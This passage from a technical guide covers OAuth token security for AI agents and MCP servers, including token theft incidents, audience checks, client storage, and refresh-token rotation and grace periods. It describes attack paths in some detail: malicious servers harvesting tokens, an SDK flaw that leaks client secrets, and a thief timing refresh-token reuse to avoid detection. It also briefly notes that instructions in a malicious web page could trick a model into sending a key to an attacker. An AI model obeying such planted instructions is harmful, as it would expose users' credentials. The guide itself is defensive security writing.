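A Claude account can also give access to other services. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, as it stood in November 2026, describes how Claude can search and send mail in Gmail, change calendar entries, and read, share or delete files in Google Drive. Anyone logged in as the user could presumably ask Claude to do the same. By default Claude asks for approval before it sends a message or shares a file, but the request appears in the session, where the thief could approve it. Claude also saves what it retrieves from connected services in the chat, so a thief could read parts of a user's mail in old conversations even if the user had since disconnected Gmail. The published parts of Anthropic's notice mention only that usage was consumed, and there is no public evidence that the thieves opened connected accounts.

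The thief could have done this without seeing an OAuth token. Bold Security's *Account confusion risk in Claude connectors allows corporate data exfiltration* explains that the long-lived tokens for Claude's connectors stay on Anthropic's servers, which renew them and make every call. This kept the connector tokens away from malware on the user's computer. But the connected service gets requests from Anthropic's servers no matter who is using Claude, so the address restriction that could have stopped the Drift attacker would let these requests through.

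Several parties could have cut off the connected accounts:

- Anthropic could end the stolen session, which also ended the thief's use of the connectors.
- The user could disconnect a service in Claude, or delete Claude's access in the settings of the Google account.
- The owner of a company's Claude plan could turn off the Google connectors for everyone on it.
- A Google Workspace administrator could block Claude's application, even if the employee had connected it to a personal Claude account.

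The last option is less precise than the others because it applies to a whole organisation or department. Google also notes that the list of applications in use can take up to 48 hours to reflect a new or revoked token. The connected service can do less. According to Bold Security, Slack receives the same client ID for every Claude user and cannot tell which Claude account is behind a call. Slack therefore could not have identified the hijacked accounts without a list from Anthropic.

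### Where thieves find tokens

The most valuable place to steal agent tokens is the service that runs the agent, because it stores tokens for many customers, as Drift and Context.ai both did. A user's computer contains fewer tokens, but infostealers collect from thousands of computers at a time, so their operators don't need to choose a target in advance.

In *Signing in without actually signing in*, Okta, which sells login software, examined a batch of infostealer data posted for free on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data covered 5,871 infected computers, and 404 of them, about 7%, contained session tokens for Anthropic's services.

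| Provider | Session tokens | Not yet expired on 2 August | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% |

The shares suggest that most of the Anthropic tokens had already expired, but very few of the Google ones had. Okta checked expiry dates and did not log in with the tokens, so some of those it counts as unexpired may have stopped working after a logout or a password change. Okta's statement that most of the infected computers contained AI-related session tokens is true only if every Google login counts as AI-related, even though Google uses the same login for Gmail and its other services. Sellers give such batches away to attract subscribers, so the data they charge for may be fresher.

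Command-line agents also store credentials on the user's computer. Silverfort's *Skipping the lock* reports that on macOS, any program running under the user's account could read the credentials stored by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a single step. These included credentials for connected MCP servers, so of all the thefts described here, this one would expose MCP tokens most directly. Signing the user out of Claude might not stop the thief, who could use the copied tokens directly with the MCP servers.

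Okta also found 24 still-working plain-text API keys in its batch, for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two other AI services. The Vercel attacker found keys in the environment variables of hosted projects, and the Drift attacker looked for them in Salesforce records. Server caches and logs are also a risk, although none of the three thefts is known to have started there.

### The three cases compared

| | Drift | Context.ai and Vercel | Claude |
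|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | OAuth tokens | OAuth token | Session cookies |
| Place of theft | Vendor's cloud | Vendor's cloud, probably | Users' computers |
| Who noticed | Not public | Context.ai saw the intrusion, and Vercel's information exposed the token theft | Anthropic |
| From first known misuse to revocation | 12 days for Salesforce, at most 19 for mail | Not public | Not public |
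| Control most likely to have helped | Address restrictions, narrower permissions | Administrator approval of new applications, revocation in March | Cookies bound to the device |

MCP's audience check would not have stopped any of these thefts. The Drift attacker used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce, and the Vercel attacker used a Google token at Google. PKCE and the issuer check would not have helped either, because the thieves took credentials that had already been issued. MCP's rotation rule covers only public clients, and a service like Drift, which ran on its vendor's own servers, would normally be a confidential client.

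An MCP client that runs as a cloud service and keeps tokens for thousands of users is in much the same position as Drift was. MCP does not require such a client to revoke its tokens after a break-in. The three incidents don't show that MCP is less safe than the ordinary OAuth integrations that came before it, or how often MCP tokens are stolen. None of the incidents involved session IDs or state handles.

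## Issuing and storing access tokens

The authorization server's operator determines how useful a stolen token is to a thief by setting its lifetime, format, scope and audience. Everyone who handles the token afterwards is responsible for protecting their copies from theft.

### Lifetime

If a thief is equally likely to copy a token at any moment of its life, the stolen token has half its lifetime left on average, which is 12 hours for a 24-hour token and 5 minutes for a 10-minute one. Shorter lifetimes require more frequent renewal. If 10,000 agents each renew every 10 minutes, the authorization server receives about 17 renewal requests a second.

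| Lifetime | Average time left for a thief | Renewals per second for 10,000 agents | Agents whose token expires during a ten-minute outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 17 | All |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 3 | 17% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 0.1 | 0.7% |

A login service built for a company of that size should handle an average of seventeen small requests a second, but requests may arrive in bursts. If all the agents start at nine o'clock with ten-minute tokens, they will all renew at ten past, unless the client software picks a random moment shortly before expiry. The last column is a better argument for longer lifetimes, because an authorization server that fails for ten minutes would stop every agent with a ten-minute token but only a sixth of those with one-hour tokens.

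Short lifetimes work especially well against thieves who are slow to use what they steal, such as those who sort through infostealer data long after the theft. If a thief waits an hour after copying a token to use it, every ten-minute token has expired. But 23 out of 24 tokens with 24-hour lifetimes still work, for another eleven and a half hours on average.

A short access token lifetime limits the damage from a single leaked copy, such as a line in a log or an old backup, but not from a continuing intrusion. Malware that stays on the computer can copy each replacement token, so the thief always has a current one. If the refresh token is stored in the same place, the thief needs to read it only once. For most agents, a lifetime of ten minutes to an hour is sensible, with the lower end for tools that can move money or delete data.

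### Self-contained or opaque tokens

A JSON Web Token (JWT) contains its issuer, audience, expiry time and scope. The tool server reads these from the token and checks the signature itself, using public keys it fetches from the authorization server. An opaque token is a random string with no meaning outside the authorization server, so the tool server has to look it up there through introspection.

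If the same 10,000 agents each make six tool calls a minute, the tool servers send 1,000 of these queries a second, about sixty times the load from renewing ten-minute tokens. The servers can cache the answers, but they may then accept a cancelled token until its cached answer expires.

When the authorization server cancels an opaque token, the token stops working at the next introspection query, whereas a JWT checked only locally works until it expires. Someone who finds an opaque token in a log also learns nothing about its owner from it, while a JWT may contain a name, an email address or internal group names. JWTs are easier to use across company boundaries because the tool server needs only public keys, not an account for introspection. Short-lived JWTs therefore suit a service with many independent tool servers, while opaque tokens are better for a few high-risk tools run by the same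 company as the authorization server.

Clients should not depend on an access token's format, because OAuth treats access tokens as opaque to clients even when the string is readable (McGuinness, Hanson and Skokan, 2026, *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response*). An operator can therefore change formats without breaking clients that follow this rule.

### Scope

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) client usually doesn't know which permissions a new server's tools need. Under MCP, it should request the scope given in the server's first 401 reply. If the reply doesn't include one, the client requests every scope in the server's published list, `scopes_supported`. If an operator lists every permission there and leaves the scope out of the reply, clients will get tokens that carry every permission, and anyone who steals a token will have the same access.

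The Model Context Protocol security guide recommends starting with a small scope for low-risk reading. When a tool needs more, the server returns status 403 with the name of the missing permission, and the client asks the user for another approval. The new request should include the old permissions as well as the new one, so scopes accumulate. An agent that needs to delete one file may then hold a token that can read and delete files for hours afterward. This approach mainly protects users whose agents never need the dangerous permissions.

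Requesting permissions only when they are needed requires a person at a browser to approve them. An overnight job that reaches a tool it has no permission for will fail or wait, so if the job's tools are known in advance, it is better to approve exactly the permissions they need at the start. The server still has to check on each call whether the user may access the record, since a scope such as `files:write` doesn't specify whose files it covers.

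### Audience restriction in practice

To get a token for one particular server, the client sends that server's address in the `resource` parameter, which RFC 8707 defines. It must do so both when it sends the user to log in and when it exchanges the code for a token. For a mail server at `mcp.example.com/mail`, the parameter looks like this:

```text
resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.example.com%2Fmail
```

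The client should use the most specific address it can. If a file server runs on the same host as the intended server and the client specifies only the host, both servers may accept the token.

MCP doesn't specify how the authorization server should turn this address into an audience. One method is to copy the address into the token's `aud` field, according to *Integrating with Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a guide for the widely used open-source login server Keycloak. The table shows how three products treat the parameter. The Auth0 entry comes from Auth0's *Resource Parameter Compatibility Profile*, and the Microsoft entry comes mainly from *Identity providers*, a list that the gateway vendor Zuplo last checked on 24 July 2026.

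| Product | What it does with `resource` | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Keycloak, default | Ignores it and takes the audience from the scope | Attach the MCP server's address to each of its scopes |
| Keycloak, experimental feature on | Puts only that address in `aud`, or refuses the request | Turn on the feature and register the server's address |
| Auth0 | Uses it only with a compatibility profile, and a separate `audience` parameter overrides it | Turn on the profile |
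| Microsoft Entra ID | Does not support it | Request the audience through the scope, and make the tool server expect the ID that Entra issues |

In August 2026, more than a year after MCP began requiring clients to send the parameter, the Agentic AI Foundation reported that Keycloak 26.7 still had no native support for it.

When an authorization server doesn't recognise the `resource` parameter, the login may fail. Auth0 falls back to a default audience, which it doesn't allow for automatically registered clients, and returns an error. In the forum post *MS Fabric Remote MCP*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that Entra rejected a login to one of Microsoft's own MCP servers because the `resource` value didn't match the requested scopes. Clients can't avoid these errors by omitting the parameter, because MCP requires it.

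The `resource` parameter is meant to keep a malicious server from collecting tokens that work elsewhere. McGuinness and colleagues point out that this fails if the authorization server ignores the address in that parameter and issues a token based on the scope alone. The malicious server's operator can then use the token at any legitimate service that accepts that scope from the same authorization server.

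Keycloak's default setup does not prevent this attack, even when the legitimate server checks the audience correctly. Suppose an operator has attached the legitimate server's address to the scope `mcp:tools`. A malicious server can name that scope in its 401 reply, and the client will request it. If the user approves, Keycloak issues a token with the legitimate server's address as its audience, and the client sends it to the attacker. With the experimental feature on, Keycloak would refuse the request because nobody has registered the attacker's address.

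The client can't reliably tell which server a token is for. The token response doesn't include this information, and even if the client can read the token's audience, it may be an internal name, such as `urn:example:api`, that has no visible connection to the server's address. McGuinness and colleagues propose that the authorization server return the accepted address with the token, so that the client can compare it with the one it requested. Their proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard. For now, an operator can request a token for an unregistered address and check that the authorization server refuses.

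#### The check at the tool server

The official software kits did not always check a token's audience on the developer's behalf. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), a German report on five security advisories of 20 October, explains that the TypeScript kit accepted valid tokens meant for other services unless developers had written their own check. The flaw affected versions 1.6.0 to 1.31.0, and versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the newer server package.

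Versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 add the audience check but leave it off by default. To turn it on, the developer must pass the server's address as `expectedResource` and return the token's audience from the function that verifies tokens. If the developer does only the first, the server rejects every request. Running a patched version therefore does not show that a server checks audiences. A better test is to send the server a valid token for a different service and see whether it returns a 401.

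When audience validation rejects legitimate logins, Zuplo's *Token audience validation failed* advises configuring the server to expect whatever audience the authorization server issues, rather than turning the check off. This works well only if the audience value belongs to one server, because a token stolen from one server will also work at any other server that shares the value.

### A separate token for the API behind the server

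Many MCP servers are a layer in front of another service, such as Notion or a company's customer database. The quickest way to build one is to forward the client's token to that service's API, but MCP forbids this practice, which it calls token passthrough. The forwarded token has to be valid at the API, so the client, or anyone who steals the token, can call the API directly and bypass any rate limits and checks on the MCP server. The API's developers may also have assumed that the MCP server already checks the token.

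When an MCP server needs to call a separate API, it acts as an OAuth client of that API. It sends the user to the API's authorization server, receives a code, and uses its own client ID to exchange the code for a second token, which it stores under the user's identity. When the MCP client calls a tool, the server checks the client's token, looks up the second token for the same user, and calls the API with it. The MCP client never receives the second token. If one company runs both services, its authorization server may support token exchange (RFC 8693), which lets the MCP server exchange the client's token for one with the API as its audience, without another login.

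Many remote MCP servers that use OAuth already obtain a second token for a service behind them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 servers that used OAuth and let clients register automatically, and found that 81 of them did this. The sample left out servers that the researchers could not test, including many restricted to a company's own staff, so the share among all OAuth servers may differ.

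The second login can introduce its own weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues found servers that required PKCE from the MCP client but left it out of their own request to the API's authorization server. An MCP server that uses one fixed client ID for everyone creates another problem, because the API's authorization server may store a user's approval of that ID and skip the consent page next time. An attacker can then register a new client at the MCP server and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the attacker gets access without new approval. To prevent this, the MCP server must keep its own record of which clients each user has approved, and request approval before it forwards a new client to the API's login.

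The MCP server also stores API tokens for all its users, much as Drift did. Forbidding passthrough keeps those tokens away from clients but makes the server a more valuable target.

### Storage on the client

MCP requires clients and servers to store tokens securely but doesn't name a method. Each of the usual places is readable by somebody else.

| Place | Who else can read it | Main problem for agents |
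|---|---|---|
| Operating-system keychain | Programs that the entry's access rules allow | The rules may be too loose |
| Plaintext file | Any program running under the user's account | The file may end up in a backup or a code repository |
| Environment variable | Subprocesses, and often the user's other programs | An agent with a command line can print it |
| Hosted vault | The service that runs the vault | One break-in can expose many users |

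For a desktop client, the keychain is usually the best of these because it encrypts the token and can limit which programs read it. But the application has to set that limit, and Silverfort found that on macOS any program running under the user's account could read Claude Code's stored credentials. For a local MCP server, setting the environment variable only for the server's process, not the whole login session, keeps the token away from most other programs.

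A hosted vault stores the token on a remote service, which either makes the calls that need the token or adds the token to calls as they pass through. As with Claude's connectors, malware on the user's computer can't copy the token, but it can steal the user's login and make calls through the vault until the vault's operator closes the session.

#### Keeping tokens out of the model's context

The model never needs to see a key, but one can enter its context when a user pastes it into the chat or when a coding agent runs a command that prints its environment variables. The key may then pass to the model provider, saved transcripts and any tool the model calls next. Instructions in a malicious web page or email could also trick the model into sending the key to an attacker.

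Dodds (2026), in *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents*, warns that every agent a team connects ends up holding real API keys. He writes for Kody, a service that advertises credentials agents can use but never see. Such a service can give the model a placeholder and have a proxy outside the agent replace it with the real key, but only in requests to approved addresses. This prevents the model from leaking the key, but an agent that has been tricked can still ask the proxy to send a harmful request.

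### Logs, caches and redirects

Ordinary debugging logs on a tool server can end up storing access tokens, so the operator should remove the Authorization header before anything is written, including by proxies, tracing tools and crash reporters. MCP also prohibits tokens in URL query strings, which servers and proxies commonly log. Staff who need to follow a token through the logs can label it with its SHA-256 hash, which can't be used to make requests. The same hash can be the key in a cache of validated tokens, whose entries should expire no later than the tokens.

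The server can't store the second token as a hash, because it has to send the token itself to the API. Encryption helps if a thief obtains only the database, but not if the thief can use the system that decrypts the token, as the attacker did at Vercel.

Clients can also leak credentials by following a redirect. KIberblick reports that another of the October advisories concerned TypeScript clients that followed a server's redirect to a different domain and sent their custom headers there, including API keys. With some types of redirect, they also resent the request body, which during a login or renewal could contain a refresh token and the client's secret. Updating is enough to fix this flaw, but anyone who can't rule out such a past redirect should replace the keys.

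### Client credentials keyed to their issuer

Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has required clients to record which authorization server issued each stored client ID and secret, and to use them only with that server.

If a client stores its secret under the MCP server's address, and that server later names an authorization server run by an attacker, the client will find the secret and send it to the attacker. If the client stores the secret under the authorization server that issued it, it will find no entry for the new one. It then has to register again, or show an error if someone had entered the credentials by hand. Clients that use a web address as their ID don't need to register again, because any authorization server can look up the same address.

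The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that a flaw in the official Python SDK could let a malicious MCP server make affected clients send it their client secret, authorization code and PKCE verifier. PKCE offered no protection because the client sent the verifier too. Cycode, the security company that found the flaw, used the stolen values in a test to get a valid token from the real login service. Two of the affected login methods were for software that runs without a user, so no user had to approve the login.

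Storing credentials by issuer works only if the client also checks the issuer name in the metadata. Affected versions did not always check it, so a malicious server could name the real authorization server but give the attacker's address for the token request.

Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, released on 7 September, contain the fix. But for the two methods without a user, according to the advisory, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", the setting that names the right authorization server. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default. Operators also have to delete stored registrations once, because the old entries have no issuer attached. If a client may have connected to an untrusted server, they should also replace its secret, which works until someone changes it.

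### Static API keys

A static API key has no expiry, so how long a stolen key works depends on how often the company replaces it. If the company replaces it every 90 days, a key stolen at a random moment works for another 45 days on average, about 13,000 times the five-minute average for a ten-minute token. Many companies have no replacement schedule, so a stolen key works until someone notices the theft.

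Static tokens and API keys are nearly as common as OAuth. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet, of which 29% used a static token or API key, 30% used OAuth and 41% had no authentication. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 92% of a smaller set of 414 servers lacked OAuth. In the cases reported to developers, the static tokens were often predictable or empty, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to steal one.

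A static key can be reasonable for one person's own server, or for an API that offers nothing else. Each agent should then have its own key, so that the operator can replace one without stopping the other agents. Each key should have the fewest permissions the service allows and, where possible, work only from specified network addresses. Replacing a key without interruption requires a service that accepts two keys at once. The operator creates the new key, moves the agent to it, checks that nothing still uses the old key, and then deletes the old key. If agents reach the API through an MCP server, the key can stay on that server while the agents use short-lived tokens, so malware on a user's computer finds only the tokens.

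## Renewing access: refresh tokens, rotation and reuse detection

Ten-minute access tokens are practical only if the client can replace them without sending the user back to a browser. Refresh tokens allow this, which also makes them more attractive to thieves. According to the IETF's RFC 9700, a refresh token represents everything the user has authorized that client to do. The usual defence for public clients is rotation with reuse detection. It detects theft quickly if the legitimate client renews often, but it can also lock out legitimate agents whose requests overlap or get lost.

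### How a client asks for a refresh token

An agent needs a refresh token if its work outlasts its first access token and nobody will be there to log in again. A five-minute job doesn't need one. Neither does software that acts on its own behalf, because it can get another access token with its own credentials.

OAuth has no standard way to request a refresh token. The client signals that it can use one by listing `refresh_token` among the `grant_types` in its registration, and the authorization server decides whether to issue it. OpenID Connect (OIDC), a login standard built on OAuth, adds the `offline_access` scope, which lets the client request one explicitly. Some authorization servers issue refresh tokens only to clients that request this scope. According to Okta's *Refresh access tokens*, the client must include the scope when it sends the user to log in, not when it exchanges the code.

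Before July 2026, MCP had little guidance on refresh tokens. The proposal *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance* (SEP-2207; Dawson, 2026) reported that major clients such as Cursor, Claude and VS Code weren't requesting `offline_access` because they didn't know whether a given authorization server supported or required it. In a post for Arcade, where he works, Dawson describes the result as a connection that works in a demo and fails when the user opens the laptop the next morning. In the forum post *MCP PKCE oAuth flow is not using refresh token*, a Cursor user reported in March 2026 that the editor had a refresh token but asked for a new login instead of using it.

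The July revision of the Model Context Protocol adopted the proposal. A client that wants refresh tokens SHOULD list the grant type, and MAY add `offline_access` if the authorization server's metadata includes that scope. Tool servers SHOULD NOT ask for `offline_access`, because no tool needs a refresh token to run. The authorization server can still refuse to issue a refresh token. But at a service like Okta, a client that skips the optional scope won't get one. Developers of long-running agents should therefore request the scope whenever the metadata lists it.

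Dawson rejected the simpler rule of always issuing refresh tokens because some clients can't store them safely. He also warns that clients write their own registration data, so a malicious one can claim to support refresh tokens to get long-lived access. To limit this risk, an authorization server can issue refresh tokens only to clients from domains it trusts.

### The rotation algorithm

To renew its access, a public MCP client sends the authorization server a POST request with these four fields, where `R1` stands for the refresh token:

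```text
client_id=desktop-agent
resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.example.com%2Fmail
grant_type=refresh_token
refresh_token=R1
```

An authorization server that rotates refresh tokens keeps a record of each one, with a hash of the token, the client, the expiry time, whether anyone has used it, and the ID of its family. The family is all the refresh tokens descended from one grant. The server then works through these steps:

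1. Find the record for `R1`, and refuse the request if there is none.
2. Check that `R1` belongs to this client, and that the token and its grant are still valid.
3. If the record says that `R1` has already been used, revoke the whole family and the grant, and refuse the request.
4. Otherwise, mark `R1` as used and store a successor, `R2`, with the same family ID and the same scope.
5. Send the client `R2` and a new access token.

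The client must then replace `R1` with `R2` in its own storage.

The server has to check that the token is unused and mark it as used in a single database operation. Otherwise two simultaneous requests could both find `R1` unused, and the thief and the client would each get a working successor. The server also has to remember used tokens. If it deletes them, a replayed token looks like any unknown string, and the server can't tell which family to revoke. Alternatively, Hardt and colleagues suggest putting the grant's identity inside the refresh token and protecting it with a signature.

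Refusing the old token without revoking its successor can leave the honest user worse off. If the thief redeems `R1` first, the client gets an error and the user has to log in again, which creates a new grant while the thief keeps renewing the old one. WorkOS's *Session resilience* describes the error and new login that follow a late replay, but not whether the successor is revoked. An operator can find out by redeeming a token, presenting it again later, and then trying the successor.

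#### Public and confidential clients

The OAuth 2.1 draft requires servers to rotate public clients' refresh tokens or bind them to a key, while MCP requires rotation for these clients. Confidential clients must authenticate at every renewal, and the draft lets the server send them a new refresh token without cancelling the old one.

Default settings may not meet that requirement. Okta rotates refresh tokens by default only for single-page web applications, while mobile apps and ordinary web applications keep the same token until it expires. An operator who registers a desktop MCP client as a mobile app, probably the closest of Okta's types, has to turn rotation on.

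Confidential clients may also benefit from rotating refresh tokens. When the OAuth working group debated the rules in 2020, Torsten Lodderstedt, who co-wrote the draft, considered client authentication sufficient for these clients. Vittorio Bertocci of Auth0 replied that client secrets can leak too, and that rotation might then reveal the theft. The Drift incident supports Bertocci's view, since the attacker could plausibly have copied Drift's client credentials. If the attacker had renewed a rotating token, Drift's next renewal would have triggered reuse detection.

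### A theft, minute by minute

Suppose access tokens last an hour, and the tool server checks only their signature, audience and expiry. The client renews its access token when it expires.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:50 | The client renews and receives `R1` |
| 10:00 | A thief copies `R1` |
| 10:05 | The thief redeems `R1` and receives `R2` and an access token that lasts until 11:05 |
| 10:50 | The client presents `R1`, and the server revokes the family and the grant |
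| 11:05 | The thief's access token expires |

The thief has an hour of access, including 15 minutes after the server detects the reuse. If the thief had also renewed at 10:49, the last access token would have lasted until 11:49. In general, if the client always renews on time, the thief loses access at most two access-token lifetimes after the theft, which is two hours with one-hour tokens and 20 minutes with ten-minute tokens. When Okta detects reuse, it also invalidates every access token issued since the user logged in, but a tool server that validates tokens locally will still accept them until they expire.

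If the thief waits until 10:55, the client has already exchanged `R1` for `R2`. The thief gets nothing, but the attempt still triggers reuse detection, and the user has to log in again. Rotation is very effective against old copies, such as those in backups or in infostealer data sold weeks later. But anyone who finds a public client's old refresh token in a log can use it to cut off the client's access while the grant is still active.

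The result is much worse if the client is idle. Suppose the thief copies the current refresh token at 17:00 on Friday, just before the user closes the laptop, and the agent next runs at 9:00 on Monday. The thief can renew every hour for 64 hours without setting off an alarm, because nobody else presents a used token. If the user never opens the application again, the alarm will never go off. A thief with malware on the computer can plan for this by copying each new token and waiting for the machine to go offline before redeeming the latest one.

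A thief who uses only a stolen access token doesn't set off the alarm either, since the authorization server sees no unusual renewal.

### False alarms

Honest clients also present used refresh tokens. There are three common causes:

- **Parallel workers.** Two workers notice at the same moment that their shared access token has expired, and both send `R1`. The server gives the first one `R2`, treats the second request as theft, and revokes `R2` as well.
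- **A lost response.** The server marks `R1` as used and sends `R2`, but the connection drops before `R2` arrives. The client still has only `R1` and tries it again.
- **A crash.** The client receives `R2` but stops before saving it. After a restart it loads `R1` from storage.

Participants in the 2020 debate disagreed about how often this happens. Madden (2020), in *First Draft of OAuth 2.1*, reported that several customers had resisted rotation, particularly for mobile apps, because they feared too many false alarms on unreliable networks. Bertocci knew of deployments that had started with rotation on by default and later made it optional because of the errors and the effect on their call centres. Lodderstedt had run authorization servers with rotation and replay detection for several years, for native apps with millions of users, and had never seen a customer complain.

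Each experience may be typical of its setting. A phone app usually runs as one process with its own token, whereas Bertocci was also concerned about distributed systems that share a token cache. An agent application with parallel workers is more like those distributed systems, and a false alarm can also stop its unattended jobs.

Claude Code had several such problems in 2026, according to *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude*, a list kept by MintMCP, which sells an MCP gateway. A February release fixed a race between running copies of the program. In April, Anthropic fixed a fault that let a renewal go ahead without its lock when several processes competed for it, and another that let a renewal on macOS overwrite a newer token in the keychain. Until a fix in May, Claude Code could also lose refresh tokens when it renewed access to several MCP servers at once, so some users had to log in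 every day. This last fault involved tokens for different servers, which suggests that a lock on each token isn't enough if the tokens share a file or keychain entry.

### Preventing false alarms without helping the thief

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | What the thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refresher with a lock | Collisions between workers | Lost responses and crashes | Nothing |
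| Grace period | Collisions, lost responses and crashes, if the retry comes in time | Late retries | Time in which a used token still works |
| Separate grant for each worker | Collisions between workers | Lost responses and crashes | More tokens to steal, some of them idle |

#### A single refresher

A lock lets only one worker renew the tokens at a time. A worker that gets the lock must first read the stored tokens again, because another worker may have renewed them while it waited. If the access token is still old, the worker renews it, saves both new tokens and releases the lock.

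It is even better for one process to hold the refresh token and give the workers only access tokens. A thief who breaks into a worker then gets a token that expires within the hour. However, workers on different machines need a shared service for this, and they all stop when it fails.

#### Grace periods

A grace period lets a refresh token work again for a short time after its first use. Aaron Parecki (2021), another author of the OAuth 2.1 draft, considered this bad for security, but noted that many customers of his employer, Okta, ask for it because of unreliable mobile networks. Neil Madden (2021), in *Rotating RTs and grace periods*, found grace periods more acceptable for refresh tokens bound to a key, but wondered whether rotation would then add anything.

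Curity's *Refresh-token-revocation (Section)* and Airlock's *Grace period for single-use refresh tokens* both warn that the setting weakens protection against replay. The table shows how long used tokens keep working at seven services. The last two entries come from the developer forum posts *OAuth rotating tokens* and *Is the 1-hour refresh-token retry window a stable contract*. The rest come from vendors' documentation, including Ory's *Graceful refresh token rotation* and AWS's *RefreshTokenRotationType*.

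| Service | Grace period |
|---|---|
| Curity | None by default |
| Okta | 30 seconds by default, adjustable from 0 to 60 |
| WorkOS | 30 seconds |
| Amazon Cognito | Up to 60 seconds, if the operator turns on rotation |
| Ory | Off unless configured, then up to 5 minutes, or 180 days on some self-hosted versions with a limit on reuses |
| Atlassian | 10 minutes |
| Shopify, offline tokens | 1 hour |

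When a refresh request is repeated within the grace period, WorkOS and Shopify return the same tokens as the first time. If a thief and a client both redeem `R1` in that period, they both hold `R2`, and one of them will probably trigger reuse detection later by presenting `R2` after the other has used it. To return the same tokens, the server has to keep `R2` in recoverable form for a while, because it can't recover the token from a hash.

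Ory instead issues a new pair of tokens for each request. The thief and the client then hold different successors, and each can renew its own line of tokens without presenting a used one, so the theft may never trigger reuse detection. Ory links both lines to the same consent, so the user can end both by withdrawing it, but someone has to discover the theft first. In *Implementation questions around refresh token rotation* (2020), one implementer argued for treating several successors as equivalent because network requests don't always finish in the order they started, but returning the same tokens is still safer.

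A long grace period can disable reuse detection. Suppose the period is one hour and both the thief and the client renew every hour. Whichever renews second always does so within an hour of the first, so the server issues it the same new tokens and never detects the reuse. The grace period should therefore be much shorter than the usual time between renewals.

Auth0's *Difference between Refresh Token Reuse Interval and Token Generated in Future Leeway* adds that only the most recently exchanged token can be reused. If a client exchanges `R1` for `R2` and then `R2` for `R3`, all within 60 seconds, `R2` still works but `R1` does not. This blocks a thief with a slightly older copy, but it can also block a slow worker if two other workers have renewed in the meantime.

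The client has to retry before the grace period ends. WorkOS recommends retrying with the same refresh token after a timeout, a network error, a 429 response or a server error, and logging in again only after an `invalid_grant` error or once the retries run out. If the client waits 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 seconds between attempts, the fifth retry comes 31 seconds after the first request, which is too late for a 30-second grace period. A client that waits a minute for the original response is too late on its first retry. Renewing a few minutes before the access token expires lets the agent keep working while the client retries, but it doesn't extend the grace period.

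#### Separate grants

If each worker has its own grant, workers can't collide over a shared refresh token, and a false alarm stops only one of them. But the user has to approve each grant, which is reasonable for three long-lived agents but not for two hundred short-lived workers. Each grant also adds a refresh token to protect. If a worker is idle, a thief who copies its token can use it undetected until the worker next tries to refresh.

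For most agent applications, the best choice is a single refresher and a grace period of about 30 seconds during which the server returns the same tokens. Separate grants suit agents that run on different machines or have different permissions, because an operator can stop one agent without stopping the others.

### Idle and absolute limits

An idle limit ends a refresh token that nobody has used for some time. An absolute limit ends the whole family at a fixed time after the user's login, no matter how often the client renews. The forum post *Never getting a new refresh token on token endpoint* explains that in Okta, each use extends the idle limit, but never past the absolute one. Rotation doesn't extend the absolute limit, because the new token inherits the expiry date of the original.

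An idle limit disables a stolen refresh token left unused on a discarded laptop, but not one in active use, because each renewal restarts the clock. Only the absolute limit is certain to end the weekend theft if the user never returns. Okta defaults to a seven-day idle limit and no absolute limit, so a client or a thief who renews at least once a week can keep the same grant for years. Aembit's *Refresh token support for MCP authorization flows* (2026) describes an authorization server for MCP that combines single-use refresh tokens with a configurable absolute limit.

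For unattended jobs, the idle limit should be slightly longer than the longest normal gap between runs. A job that runs every weeknight has a 72-hour gap over the weekend, so a four-day limit is enough. Under a seven-day limit, a weekly job could fail if one run starts a little late, and a monthly job would fail every time.

A client on an always-on machine can instead renew on a schedule, even when it has no work. In the weekend example, hourly renewals would cut the time before the alarm from 64 hours to at most one. They would also keep unused grants alive indefinitely, so scheduled renewal makes sense only with an absolute limit on a grant's lifetime.

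#### When a person should consent again

Neither OAuth nor MCP sets a maximum time before a person has to approve an unattended job again. A reasonable starting point is 30 days for an agent that only reads data and seven days for one that can delete records or move money. Shorter limits reduce how long an unnoticed theft can last, but they require more approvals. An organisation with 1,000 such jobs would need about 33 approvals a day under a 30-day limit and 143 under a seven-day limit, and people who see that many consent pages may stop reading them. A job meant to run permanently works better with its own identity and the client credentials grant, with an administrator reviewing its access in place of repeated user approval.

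The approval should also come at a convenient time. OAuth has no way to give the client its refresh token's expiry time, and Hardt and colleagues argue that none is needed, because the client could not do anything different with the information. This is doubtful for an unattended agent. If its token were due to expire on Saturday night, the client could use that information to ask the user to log in on Friday afternoon. Claude Code already does something similar for Claude's own login, though not for MCP grants. Since November 2026, unattended runs with text output have printed a warning starting ten days before the stored login ends (Anthropic, 2026). Operators who set an absolute limit can get much the same effect for MCP by recording the date of each login and reminding users before the limit is reached.

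### Narrow access tokens from a broad refresh token

An overnight agent that might have to delete a file usually carries that permission in every access token, since nobody will be there to approve it later. Parecki (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope*, a draft of 24 July, proposes a way around this. The user approves all the permissions at the start, but the first access token carries only what the agent needs immediately. A new field, `refresh_token_scope`, tells the client what else it can request later:

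```json
{
  "access_token": "A1",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "scope": "files:read",
  "refresh_token": "R1",
  "refresh_token_scope": "files:read files:delete"
}
```

When the agent has to delete something, it redeems the refresh token and asks for `files:delete` alone. The server can give the resulting access token a short lifetime, such as five minutes. A thief who copies an access token from a log will then usually get a read-only one.

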